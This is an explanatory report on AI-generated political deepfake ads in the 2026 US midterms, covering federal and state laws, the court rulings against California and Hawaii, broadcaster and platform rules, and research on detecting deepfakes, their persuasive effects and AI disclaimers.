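The FCC, which regulates stations rather than campaigns, proposed a disclosure rule in July 2024. *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) would have required radio and television stations to ask each political advertiser whether its ad contained AI-generated content. If the advertiser said yes, the station would have had to air a disclosure immediately before or during the ad and record the use of AI in its political file, the public record of its political ad sales. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the commissioners approved the proposal 3–2 along party lines.

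Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called the proposal part of an effort by the Democratic National Committee to change the rules "at the eleventh hour" (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final rule.

The rule would have given the Wesleyan Media Project's researchers official records of AI-generated ads on television and radio. It would not have covered videos released only online, including the NRSC's Schumer and Talarico deepfakes.

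In 2024 a Senate committee approved two bills led by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with Republican co-sponsors, but neither became law. One would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, and the other would have required AI disclaimers.

In July 2026 two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, reintroduced the AI Ads Act. IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026) reports that the bill would extend the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to content made wholly or partly with AI and drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be "damaging". It describes the bill's target as the fraudulent use of a candidate's likeness or voice to misrepresent the candidate's positions. This test would fit an invented confession better than current law does, but the NRSC could still argue that its Talarico video represented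 his positions accurately, since he had written the posts.

Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push their own legislation in 2027 if they regained power. In the first month after the vote, no one appears to have introduced a new federal bill aimed specifically at these ads.

Some Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and private plaintiffs, not the federal government, brought the lawsuits against the California, Hawaii and Minnesota laws.

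### Three kinds of state law

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026. Twenty-eight required a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with an AI warning. These figures come from Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), an article by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver. California and Texas passed the first such laws in 2019, but most states waited until 2024 or later.

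State disclosure laws vary in what they cover. Louisiana requires an AI disclaimer on certain ads that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that use artificial versions of public figures' voices. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Viewers don't see this label, but a reporter or investigator could use it to check where a video came from.

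Minnesota bans election deepfakes for at least 90 days before an election, compared with 30 in Texas. It is a crime to distribute a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, if the distributor knows, or has good reason to know, that it is a deepfake. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting begins. A state or local candidate who breaks the law must also give up the nomination or office, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

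Maryland has the only year-round ban among the three. The ban would cover a deepfake released long before an election, such as the video of Talarico that the NRSC posted in March. But only the state can enforce it, so a candidate who appears in a deepfake has to persuade officials to act.

The difference in timing matters because campaigns released many of these ads early. Many state laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The 60-day period before the general election began on 4 September, the day the Wesleyan Media Project published its count of 164 AI-generated ads. Some of those ads came out shortly before primaries, when a similar restriction could have applied, and sponsors may have kept running others into the autumn. But a 60-day law would not have stopped a sponsor from releasing an unlabelled deepfake of a general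 election opponent in the summer.

Published counts of state laws ranged from 29 to more than 30 during the summer. Pluribus News reported that Public Citizen and the legislatures' association both counted 31 in July. Axios put the number at 29 in August and noted that courts had struck down laws in California and Hawaii, which probably explains the difference. But California could still be counted, because the rulings against it did not concern AB 2355, a separate law that requires political committees to label ads they generate or substantially alter with AI.

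Counts also depend on what qualifies as an election deepfake law. WashU Law's table of 24 states omits Texas and Maryland but includes an Idaho law on sexually explicit synthetic media. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* counts laws that protect a person's likeness or voice more generally. In Montana and Virginia, for example, a candidate could sue over an unauthorised AI imitation much as a company would sue over its trademark. These laws can apply to an attack ad even if legislators passed them without elections in mind.

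Massachusetts still had no such law in late August because its Senate had not acted on the House's bills, according to *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026).

### The ruling against California

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and the Supreme Court has held that even deliberate lies do not automatically lose that protection. When a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

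California's law, AB 2839, failed that test on 29 August 2025. The case began with a parody ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", made in July 2024 using a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice. He labelled it as parody and disclosed that the sound or pictures were digitally generated. Elon Musk then shared it on X without either notice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called Musk's post misleading and later signed AB 2839. Kohls sued, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert joined the case.

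AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It applied if the media showed candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said and was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or chances of winning. Other provisions protected election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer stating that the maker had manipulated the media.

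The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found three kinds of discrimination in the law in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The law singled out speech about elections and treated deepfakes that hurt a candidate differently from those that helped. It also set easier rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates who posted deepfakes of themselves than for other people. Any one of these was enough to require strict scrutiny.

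The judge, John Mendez, accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire as evidence of the danger. But he thought the state had turned to censorship before trying other measures. People harmed by a deepfake could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could also pay to educate the public or rely on fact-checking, such as X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts.

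Mendez also objected to the disclaimer. California required text so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory notice on satire "would kill the joke". The state had asked him to treat the notice like an ordinary campaign finance disclosure, which courts examine less strictly. He refused because the law forced humorists to add the government's words to creative work.

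Finally, he found the law too vague. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate promises open borders. It might offend some voters but please the candidate's supporters, so nobody could say in advance whether it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody broke the law.

The injunction stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the plaintiffs but does not automatically protect anyone else. The court condemned the law as a whole, and others could cite its reasoning.

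California legislators were trying again to regulate AI-generated campaign content in August 2026. An AI-generated ad had already shown Newsom operating a robotic "Democratic Party machine" that chooses Xavier Becerra as the next governor, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). Because the machine is an obvious metaphor, the ad is closer to the satire that Mendez wanted to protect than to the robocalls.

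### The ruling against Hawaii

A federal judge permanently blocked enforcement of Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect again for the election year. The Babylon Bee was again a plaintiff, along with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. She wanted to share AI-generated images of the state's governor, Josh Green, holding signs with messages such as "Satire and parody require labels".

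The act prohibited distributing deceptive AI-generated or digitally altered ads "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing voters' behaviour. It applied in even-numbered years, from the start of February until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, and distribution with intent to cause violence was a felony. Ads with a disclaimer were exempt, but in a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered existing material also had to cite the originals.

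The judge, Shanlyn Park, followed much of Mendez's reasoning. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that deepfakes can confuse voters and that Hawaii had a compelling interest in preventing this. But Park found no evidence that legislators had considered less restrictive measures. The state's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy can recognise deepfakes more easily, but said that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban. Park did not accept this as a reason to restrict speech.

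Park was also troubled by how much the act covered. The state's lawyers conceded that it could apply to an image sent privately to one person. It also covered media made with any "digital technology", which it did not define, so a minor edit to a photograph might count. The act applied to deepfakes that helped candidates as well as those that hurt them, but Park expected enforcement to be one-sided because candidates would have no reason to sue over a deepfake that won them votes.

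*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes both defeats to a failure to exempt satire, but California's law did exempt satire that carried a disclaimer, and both judges also objected to vague standards of harm and the lack of narrower alternatives. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the Hawaii decision an important victory for "satiric commentary". The decision also suggests that other states' disclosure laws are vulnerable, because Hawaii's prohibition allowed speakers to avoid it by adding a disclaimer, which is essentially how a disclosure law works.

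### The unfinished challenge to Minnesota

Kohls also sued Minnesota, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the state's law while the case continued, but did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The court found that Kohls had no standing to sue, because the law covers only a video "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it". His video was labelled as parody, so viewers could not reasonably take it as fact, and the law did not threaten him. Franson had standing because she shared the video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for as a legislator, and the court held that this unexplained delay justified refusing emergency relief.

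Under this reading, a clear enough label can take a video outside the definition of a deepfake in Minnesota's ban, even though the law has no written exception for labelled deepfakes. Kohls used the word "PARODY" and a separate notice about digital editing. A sponsor who put only a faint "AI GENERATED" in a corner could not count on the same result, because viewers might miss the label and think the video is real.

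Kohls and Franson asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Their lawyers' petition argued that the statute "bans political speech" and that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). The court declined. The case then went on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X, according to the same lawyers' running account, *Kohls v. Ellison* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024). Neither suit had stopped Minnesota from enforcing its ban during the midterm campaigns.

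Minnesota may have to rebuild part of its evidence before a judge rules on the constitutional question. Its attorney general, Keith Ellison, had submitted a statement in which Jeff Hancock, an academic expert, said that free speech alone was not enough to counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT to help draft the statement, which cited an article that did not exist. The district court excluded the statement in January 2025. California and Hawaii later lost their cases largely because they could not prove that free speech alone was not enough.

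### The states' case, and which laws might survive

California argued that deceiving voters is a form of fraud, and that AB 2839 punished only fabrications presented as authentic records and meant to manipulate how people voted, not opinions or ordinary exaggeration. Both states also argued that corrections come too late. Their experts said that deepfakes spread too quickly for a reply to catch up and are "sticky", meaning that people remember them.

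Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer an injury, whereas AB 2839 required only probable harm. Hawaii's lawyers said much of what their act restricted was defamatory and therefore unprotected. Park replied that if defamation law already covered the material, the state had not shown why it needed another law.

The judges' alternatives are weaker during a campaign than they seem. A defamation case can outlast an election, and damages cannot change votes already cast. Candidates can reply immediately, but Democrats have found that a reply also draws more attention to the deepfake. Still, the laws the states were defending covered much more than last-minute deceptions by campaigns. Hawaii's restrictions lasted nine months and covered private messages, so the state could not easily argue that it had intervened only where there was no time for a correction.

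Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could target demonstrable falsehoods about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could also limit the right to sue to candidates who have been harmed. A law about voting procedures would cover a robocall giving the wrong election day, but none of the main attack ads of 2026, which made false claims about people.

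A law requiring a modest notice on paid ads from campaigns and political committees is probably more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban. These sponsors already have to identify themselves, and a short line of text would interfere less with an ordinary attack ad than a full-screen warning does with a joke. But Mendez and Park both said that even accurate compulsory notices on non-commercial speech face strict scrutiny. Their decisions do not bind judges in other states, and neither case involved an ad from a candidate or party. The legal standing of the 28 disclosure laws will remain uncertain until a court considers such an ad.

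### Broadcasters

A television or radio station has much less freedom to reject a candidate's ad than an outside group's. Under the federal Communications Act, a station that sells time to a legally qualified candidate may not censor what the candidate broadcasts. Commercial stations must also give candidates for federal office reasonable access to air time. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue a station for airing a defamatory statement in a candidate's broadcast, because the station has no power to remove it.

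The protection applies only if the candidate takes part in the ad with a recognisable voice or picture. Ken Paxton appears at the end of "King James" to say that he approved the message. If his campaign had bought time for it on a Texas station, the station could not have refused the ad for attributing to Talarico words he never said, or demanded that Paxton cut the Bible scene.

Stations can reject a super PAC's ad or ask for changes, and someone the ad defames can sue the station for running it. This is why lawyers for a candidate under attack write to stations, as Andy Barr's lawyer did in Kentucky over an immigration ad. Stations there could also have refused MAGA KY's "throuple" ad or insisted on a more prominent AI disclaimer.

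Press coverage of the main AI-generated attack ads of 2026 does not mention any station that refused one. Stations may have asked privately for changes, which would rarely make the news. They may also have been reluctant to refuse political ads because they earn money from them and would often have had to judge whether a deepfake was satire. Election officials in New York and Oregon had not settled that question months after receiving complaints.

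Federal law also helps explain why states tend to exempt broadcasters from their deepfake laws, since a state can hardly punish a station for airing an ad it must accept. But these exemptions can weaken the laws in court. Mendez and Park each counted special treatment for broadcasters as discrimination between speakers.

The ban on censorship does not extend to websites and social networks, which can set their own terms even for candidates.

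### Platforms

Google and Meta require political advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content, while X relies on a more general policy. TikTok does not sell political ads. The companies introduced most of these rules before the 2024 election.

| Platform | Paid political ads | Rule on synthetic content |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including YouTube | Accepts them from verified advertisers | Since November 2023, election advertisers must disclose synthetic or altered content that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events |
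| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Accepts them from authorised advertisers | Since January 2024, political advertisers must disclose realistic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not |
| X | Has accepted them again in the US since 2023 | A general policy against media that may deceive people and lead to harm |
| TikTok | Has refused them since 2019 | Users must label realistic AI-generated content |

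Google's and Meta's disclosure rules depend mainly on whether the content is realistic, not on whether it deceives anyone, so a sponsor cannot avoid them just by calling a deepfake satire. Both companies exempt minor edits such as cropping and colour correction. As written, their rules cover more ads than a disclosure law with a satire exemption, and they apply in states with no disclosure law. Georgia, for example, did not require a disclaimer on a deepfake of Ossoff, but Meta would have required a disclosure if a sponsor had paid to promote one on Facebook.

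The advertising rules rely on advertisers to declare AI content, and they do not cover ordinary posts. TikTok bans political ads, but political videos still appear on the platform.

YouTube labelled both the NRSC's Schumer video and the cartoonish one that Jasmine Crockett shared, so it did not label only realistic attacks. Meta's rule for advertisers may not have applied to Jonathan Lockwood's unlabelled videos in Oregon, because there is no report that he paid to promote them.

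The Citizens for Sanity ads against Talarico are a better test of Meta's rule, because the group paid for its campaign and the ads appeared on Facebook. The singing deepfake seems to require a disclosure even though the scene is absurd. News reports do not show whether the group told Meta it had used AI or whether Meta added its own label.

X's handling of the Harris parody shows the weakness of relying on a general policy. Klobuchar complained that the video violated X's rule against media that may "deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". Users reposted it more than 240,000 times, and X's owner had himself removed the context showing it was a joke.

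States have had little success making platforms do more. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025).

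X made the same argument against Minnesota's ban, and Judge Laura Provinzino rejected it without upholding the law. She ruled that X lacked standing because it had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with intent to influence an election, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. X's lawyer conceded the point at the hearing. X described its role as largely "uninvolved", which weakened its case for standing but suggests that it would rarely be liable under the ban. Its separate First Amendment claim remained open.

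## How voters and campaigns reacted, and whether the ads work

The law left most sponsors free to run deepfakes, so their main reason to hold back was the risk of annoying voters. Polls in 2026 suggest that the risk was real, because large majorities distrusted AI-generated political content. But someone can dislike an ad and still think less of the person it attacks. A few experiments that measured how such material affects viewers' opinions suggest that people often fail to spot the AI and that deepfakes can hurt their targets. They do not show that deepfakes hurt more than ordinary attack ads.

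### What voters told pollsters

In early March, before most of the cycle's AI-generated ads had come out, 85% of American adults thought it likely or very likely that AI-generated political content would spread misleading information about the elections. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten held this view regardless of party. Marist surveyed 1,591 adults between 2 and 4 March, mostly online or by text and 208 by telephone, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

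The question was about AI content in general, so a person could answer "very likely" without having seen an AI-generated ad, or while feeling sure that only other people would fall for one. Even with that expectation, more people chose voter fraud (33%) than misleading information (26%) when Marist asked about the biggest threat to safe and secure elections. The share choosing misleading information had been higher, at 35%, in January 2020, well before realistic AI video.

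Democratic and Republican voters differ more over AI itself. FiftyPlusOne reported that in a Siena University and New York Times survey from 11 to 15 May, 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good, 35% mostly bad and 45% neither. Among Democrats, 42% called it mostly bad, compared with 27% of Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 10% of respondents thought AI was having a positive impact on society.

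AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 adults conducted between 29 July and 10 August, found that only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. 35% expected AI to make correcting falsehoods harder, but 46% thought it would make complicated information easier to understand.

Opinion was less clear on whether AI-generated falsehoods deserve legal protection. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults between 6 and 16 March whether the law should treat false and harmful AI-generated political content as "autonomous speech" or as a tool that people use. About 45% disagreed with the "autonomous speech" option. Verasight summarized this as adults rejecting the idea, but 45% is not a majority, and the question is hard to follow. In the same survey, 80% were concerned that AI bots were answering polls in place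 of people, which would make this survey less reliable too.

None of these surveys showed people an ad. The most relevant result still comes from the consultants' association, which found that 95% of likely voters objected to putting invented words in an opponent's mouth. Those voters were judging the tactic, and a campaign might use a tactic voters condemn if it expects to gain from it.

### What campaign professionals thought

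In 2024, most campaigns avoided AI because they feared how voters would react. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns. Much of the hesitation came from the campaigns' own polls, which had found that voters were nervous about AI. Three of the companies said campaigns had agreed to buy their products only if the public never found out.

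By March 2026, strategists were telling Reuters that AI-generated videos could be persuasive and save time and money, though they stressed using them ethically. Republican strategist Brady Smith said the tools had become cheap enough for local groups, The Express Tribune reported. In February, the Republican committee in Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-generated ads against the state's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger. One ad alternated between her real response to the State of the Union address and synthetic footage of her promising "free stuff for illegals" and "gun grabs".

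The Democratic Party's national committees had not made deepfakes like the NRSC's at that point. The most prominent Democrat using AI-generated video was Gavin Newsom, who used it to mock Trump and was not running in the midterms.

An ad in Ohio's Senate race led Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project to think that more Democrats might follow. In it, a lifelike synthetic version of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate, lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabs at the leftover cake and pockets a noisemaker. "Party's over, Sherrod," the narrator says. Franz told The Washington Post that persuasion is "often tied to the emotional punch in an ad" and that AI offers creative ways to deliver it. The Jewish World Review republished the story as Shuham's *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (2026). Franz has studied political advertising since 2000, so his impression deserves some weight,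 but he had not measured the ad's effect.

Consultants had mixed feelings. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, only 15% said that generating creative content was a valuable use of AI. Sixty-five percent listed deepfakes among their top three concerns, and 60% listed misinformation. The association also asked whether it was ethical to produce a campaign ad entirely with AI, and FiftyPlusOne broke down the answers by party.

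| Consultants who called it ethical | Republican | Democratic | Nonpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the sponsor discloses the AI | 68% | 56% | 41% |
| If the sponsor does not disclose it | 20% | 11% | 6% |

Disclosure mattered much more to these consultants than party did. Even among Republicans, only one in five approved of making such an ad without telling the public, yet most AI-generated ads in this cycle had no disclaimer. The comparison is a little unfair because the survey asked about wholly synthetic ads, while the Wesleyan count includes ads with a few seconds of AI footage. Still, many of the industry's ads seem to have fallen short of what its members told their own association was right.

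### Recognising a synthetic ad

Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of synthetic videos and 76.0% of real ones in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video models. Each clip showed one person talking to the camera, making an official statement or giving a studio interview. Leading deepfake detectors did little better than chance in the same tests, a concern for the newsrooms that relied on such tools during the campaign.

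The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates the findings. Viewers called 53% of the synthetic clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, so they could partly tell them apart; blind guessing would have made those rates equal. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of clip was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is still poor protection against a deepfake like the NRSC's "dramatic reading", which also shows one politician talking to the camera.

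Voice clones are probably harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and adds that combinations of video, audio and text seem easier to detect than audio or text alone. The format of Brian Shortsleeve's mock radio ad is therefore riskier than it may seem, because listeners had no lips or hands to examine.

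A study of commercial advertising found similar results. Researchers at Syracuse University and the polling firm Ipsos showed 3,000 US consumers ten human-made brand ads and ten AI-generated ads that the researchers had made from briefs describing the originals. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that only 25% of viewers could identify an AI-generated ad with some confidence, and 40% could not tell either way.

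In a real campaign, an ad's content can reveal that it is fake even when the picture doesn't. Viewers could tell from the premise alone that James Talarico had not put on a dress and sung about his own policies. A plausible scene, such as Massie at dinner with two colleagues, gave them no such clue. People in an experiment also know that some of the clips are fake and look for them, while someone half-watching television does not. Voters may therefore recognize believable political deepfakes less often than people do in the laboratory, and absurd ones much more often.

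The 24% of real clips that viewers wrongly called fake matter too, because most political footage is genuine. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 political clips a person sees are synthetic, roughly AI's share of ad spending. At the rates in Shykula and colleagues' experiment, that person would catch about 11 of the 20 but would also call 235 of the 980 real clips fake. Only about one in 23 of the clips the person called fake would be synthetic. People are surely less suspicious at home than in a test, so the true number of false alarms must be lower, but a general warning to distrust video will still mostly lead people to distrust real video.

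Politicians can exploit doubt about what is real. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that the main harm from AI-generated media was that bad actors could dismiss something real as another deepfake, not that people would be duped. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen similarly told Jackson that AI "creates cover" for people whose wrongdoing is on tape. In September 2025, for example, Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI, after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press story cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video.

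That video was not a campaign ad, and none of the main cases in this cycle involved a candidate claiming that real footage was fake. The closest was Bridget Brink's unproven claim in Michigan that an outside group's ad was an AI deepfake. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that constant vigilance becomes "tiring" and may lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. If she is right, voters will be more likely each year to believe a candidate who denies a real recording.

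### Damage to the target

An ordinary political ad has very little effect on most viewers, so a deepfake could be more persuasive and still have little effect. In an experiment during the 2024 presidential race, an AI chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. That implies an ordinary video ad moves voters about one point. Scott Babwah Brennen, of New York University, likewise told Jackson that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates.

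In an experiment published in *Communication Research*, deepfake videos reduced support for the targeted politicians even among viewers who suspected that the footage was fake. Petrova (2026) reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that fact-checks did not undo all of the harm. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, explained to Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad may keep the negative feeling after they learn that it never happened.

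This undermines the defence that nobody believed the ad. Even if Mike Collins's campaign is right that most Georgians knew the real Jon Ossoff had not sneered at farmers, the video might still have hurt Ossoff. But a fall in support after a deepfake does not show that the AI added anything, because a narrator making the same accusation might have caused a similar fall.

Researchers at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). If that holds for campaign ads, a deepfake helps its sponsor about as much as genuine footage of the same thing would. Sponsors would then gain most from deepfakes of events no camera recorded, like the romance in the Massie deepfake, and least where genuine clips would do, as with several of the remarks in Ken Paxton's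 ad.

The brand-advertising study gives sponsors a reason for caution. The AI-generated ads were on average 14% weaker than the human-made ones on short-term effectiveness and 17% weaker on a measure of long-term brand strength, Greenwood reported. They did best when the message was direct, with a clear problem and solution, and worst when it depended on nuance or story. Many attack ads are blunt, so the gap may be smaller in politics. The study also covered only product ads, none of which included fabricated statements by a competitor.

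There is good reason to think a deepfake can work as an attack. But the claim that it works better than a conventional attack making the same charge is based mostly on the instincts of people who make or study ads.

### Backlash against the sponsor

The best-known evidence that AI-generated attacks backfire is a 2024 study by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with a disclaimer about AI. Viewers rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when the ads promoting them had a disclaimer. With attack ads, viewers were more likely to think badly of the sponsor than of the candidate attacked, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. They were also more likely to report labelled ads to the social media platform.

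The penalty was probably larger because the candidates were fictional and had no supporters. A viewer who has never heard of either candidate may judge the sponsor almost entirely by the ad, including its label. By September 2026, most Texans had years of other reasons to like or dislike Paxton.

Newer research has not settled the matter. In the Ipsos study, most participants said that learning an ad was AI-generated did not affect their opinion of the brand or their trust in it, though 79% wanted companies to be required to disclose their use of AI. These answers may not reliably predict their behaviour, since the AI-generated ads also did worse with people who hadn't recognised them as AI-generated. No one appears to have repeated the New York University test with real candidates and deepfakes as realistic as those of 2026.

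Even if the penalty is real, it affects candidates more than outside groups. Viewers cannot vote against a group such as Citizens for Sanity. Some may blame the candidate the group is helping, as both camps did in Kentucky, but others will not make the connection. A candidate who wants the benefits of a deepfake without the backlash therefore has a reason to prefer that an outside group make it. The New York University result also gives sponsors an incentive to leave out the disclaimer, because only the labelled ads made viewers think worse of them.

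Some sponsors may accept a penalty because they want something other than votes. FiftyPlusOne speculated that videos like Spencer Pratt's are meant to spread among online influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers. Rahmanan (2026) also suggested in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* that getting people to watch and share an ad may now matter as much as changing minds. An earlier example is Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad, in which a girl picking petals gives way to a nuclear explosion. It aired only once as a paid commercial but became a landmark of political persuasion. A campaign that wants attention can count the Schumer video's 1.8 million views as a success whether or not anyone changed sides.

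### What AI disclaimers change

Brennen, summarising earlier research, told Jackson that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads. Hany Farid likewise missed the "AI GENERATED" notice on the NRSC's Talarico ad. A law that requires only small print may therefore change very little, even if every sponsor obeys it.

Disclaimers that people do notice seem to have more effect on video. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and tested how voters responded. FiftyPlusOne reported that voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers, but distrusted the content more and were less receptive to the message. It did not give the sample or the size of these effects. It concluded that a labelled deepfake of Talarico might make voters more sceptical of its claims, even if a more credible ad repeated them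 later. Since some of the labelled videos were real, the labels may also have made people doubt things that were true.

An experiment with written messages found no such effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy arguments with an AI label, a human label or no label. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought AI had. Among those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. But the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, even among the 1,515 participants who believed the labels. The effect of the label did not differ significantly by party either, though older people responded somewhat worse to messages labeled as AI-written than to the same messages labeled as human-written.

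The two results can both be right. The quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, so readers who learn that AI wrote one have no strong reason to reject it. A deepfake persuades partly by seeming to show that something happened, and a label removes that evidence. If so, a noticeable disclaimer should weaken an ad that fabricates an event, like Massie's hotel visit, more than one that relies on its words, like the ad with Talarico's old posts. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, is more pessimistic. He told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers do not prevent false ads from persuading voters, The Express Tribune reported.

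The wording of a label also matters. The New York University team compared a Michigan-style label, which says that the media has been "manipulated", with a Florida label that mentions artificial intelligence. One of the researchers said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that people who saw the Michigan label generally guessed that the makers had used something like video editing, as did people who saw no label. New York's required notice also uses the word "manipulated". That word may warn viewers better than "AI", which names the tool without indicating that anything is wrong with the picture.

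A British experiment points the same way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had 1,500 people talk to a persuasive chatbot in late July 2026 and varied only what the survey disclosed about it. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its influence. A chatbot's purpose is less obvious than an attack ad's, so the result may not apply to ads. But it suggests that people need to know what someone is trying to do to them, and they can't learn that from a label reading "AI GENERATED". For a deepfake, the equivalent might be a plain statement that the person on screen never said these words.

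### Reading the November results

Commentators began drawing lessons from election results well before November. In *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop*, Scher (2026) cited the Los Angeles mayoral race to argue that cheap viral videos may attract views without winning votes. In a note on a reposted copy of McLaughlin's *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (2026), an editor hinted at the opposite lesson, observing that Thomas Massie and John Cornyn, both targets of AI-generated ads, had lost. Cornyn had also sponsored such ads, so his loss could support either argument.

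Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor of California, used AI to cast himself as a gladiator and to show his opponent, Xavier Becerra, lounging in a red robe with a box of cereal called "Fraudy Loops". Hilton lost in November (Amos, 2026, *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters*). Talarico, the target of more prominent deepfakes than perhaps any other candidate, won that month. Both results are consistent with the ads failing, but neither shows how the vote would have gone without them.

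It is hard to measure whether the ads work because sponsors chose where to use AI. National groups spend heavily in close races and against opponents they fear, so a strong candidate like Talarico attracts more deepfakes and may also be more likely to win despite them. A heavily outspent campaign like Stacy Garrity's may use AI to get press coverage. If such a campaign loses, its deepfake is not the most likely reason.

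AI-generated ads also made up only about 2% of advertising spending, so a small effect from one of them would be impossible to detect in the final vote.

The national mood, which favoured Democrats, also makes it harder to tell whether the ads worked. As early as March, 53% of registered voters told Marist Poll that they would back the Democrat for the House in their district, and 44% the Republican. Republican sponsors paid for most AI-generated advertising, so many of the candidates it was meant to help were going to do badly anyway. If a deepfake gained a Republican one point but the national swing took away four, the candidate would finish three points down and the ad would look like a failure even though it had worked.

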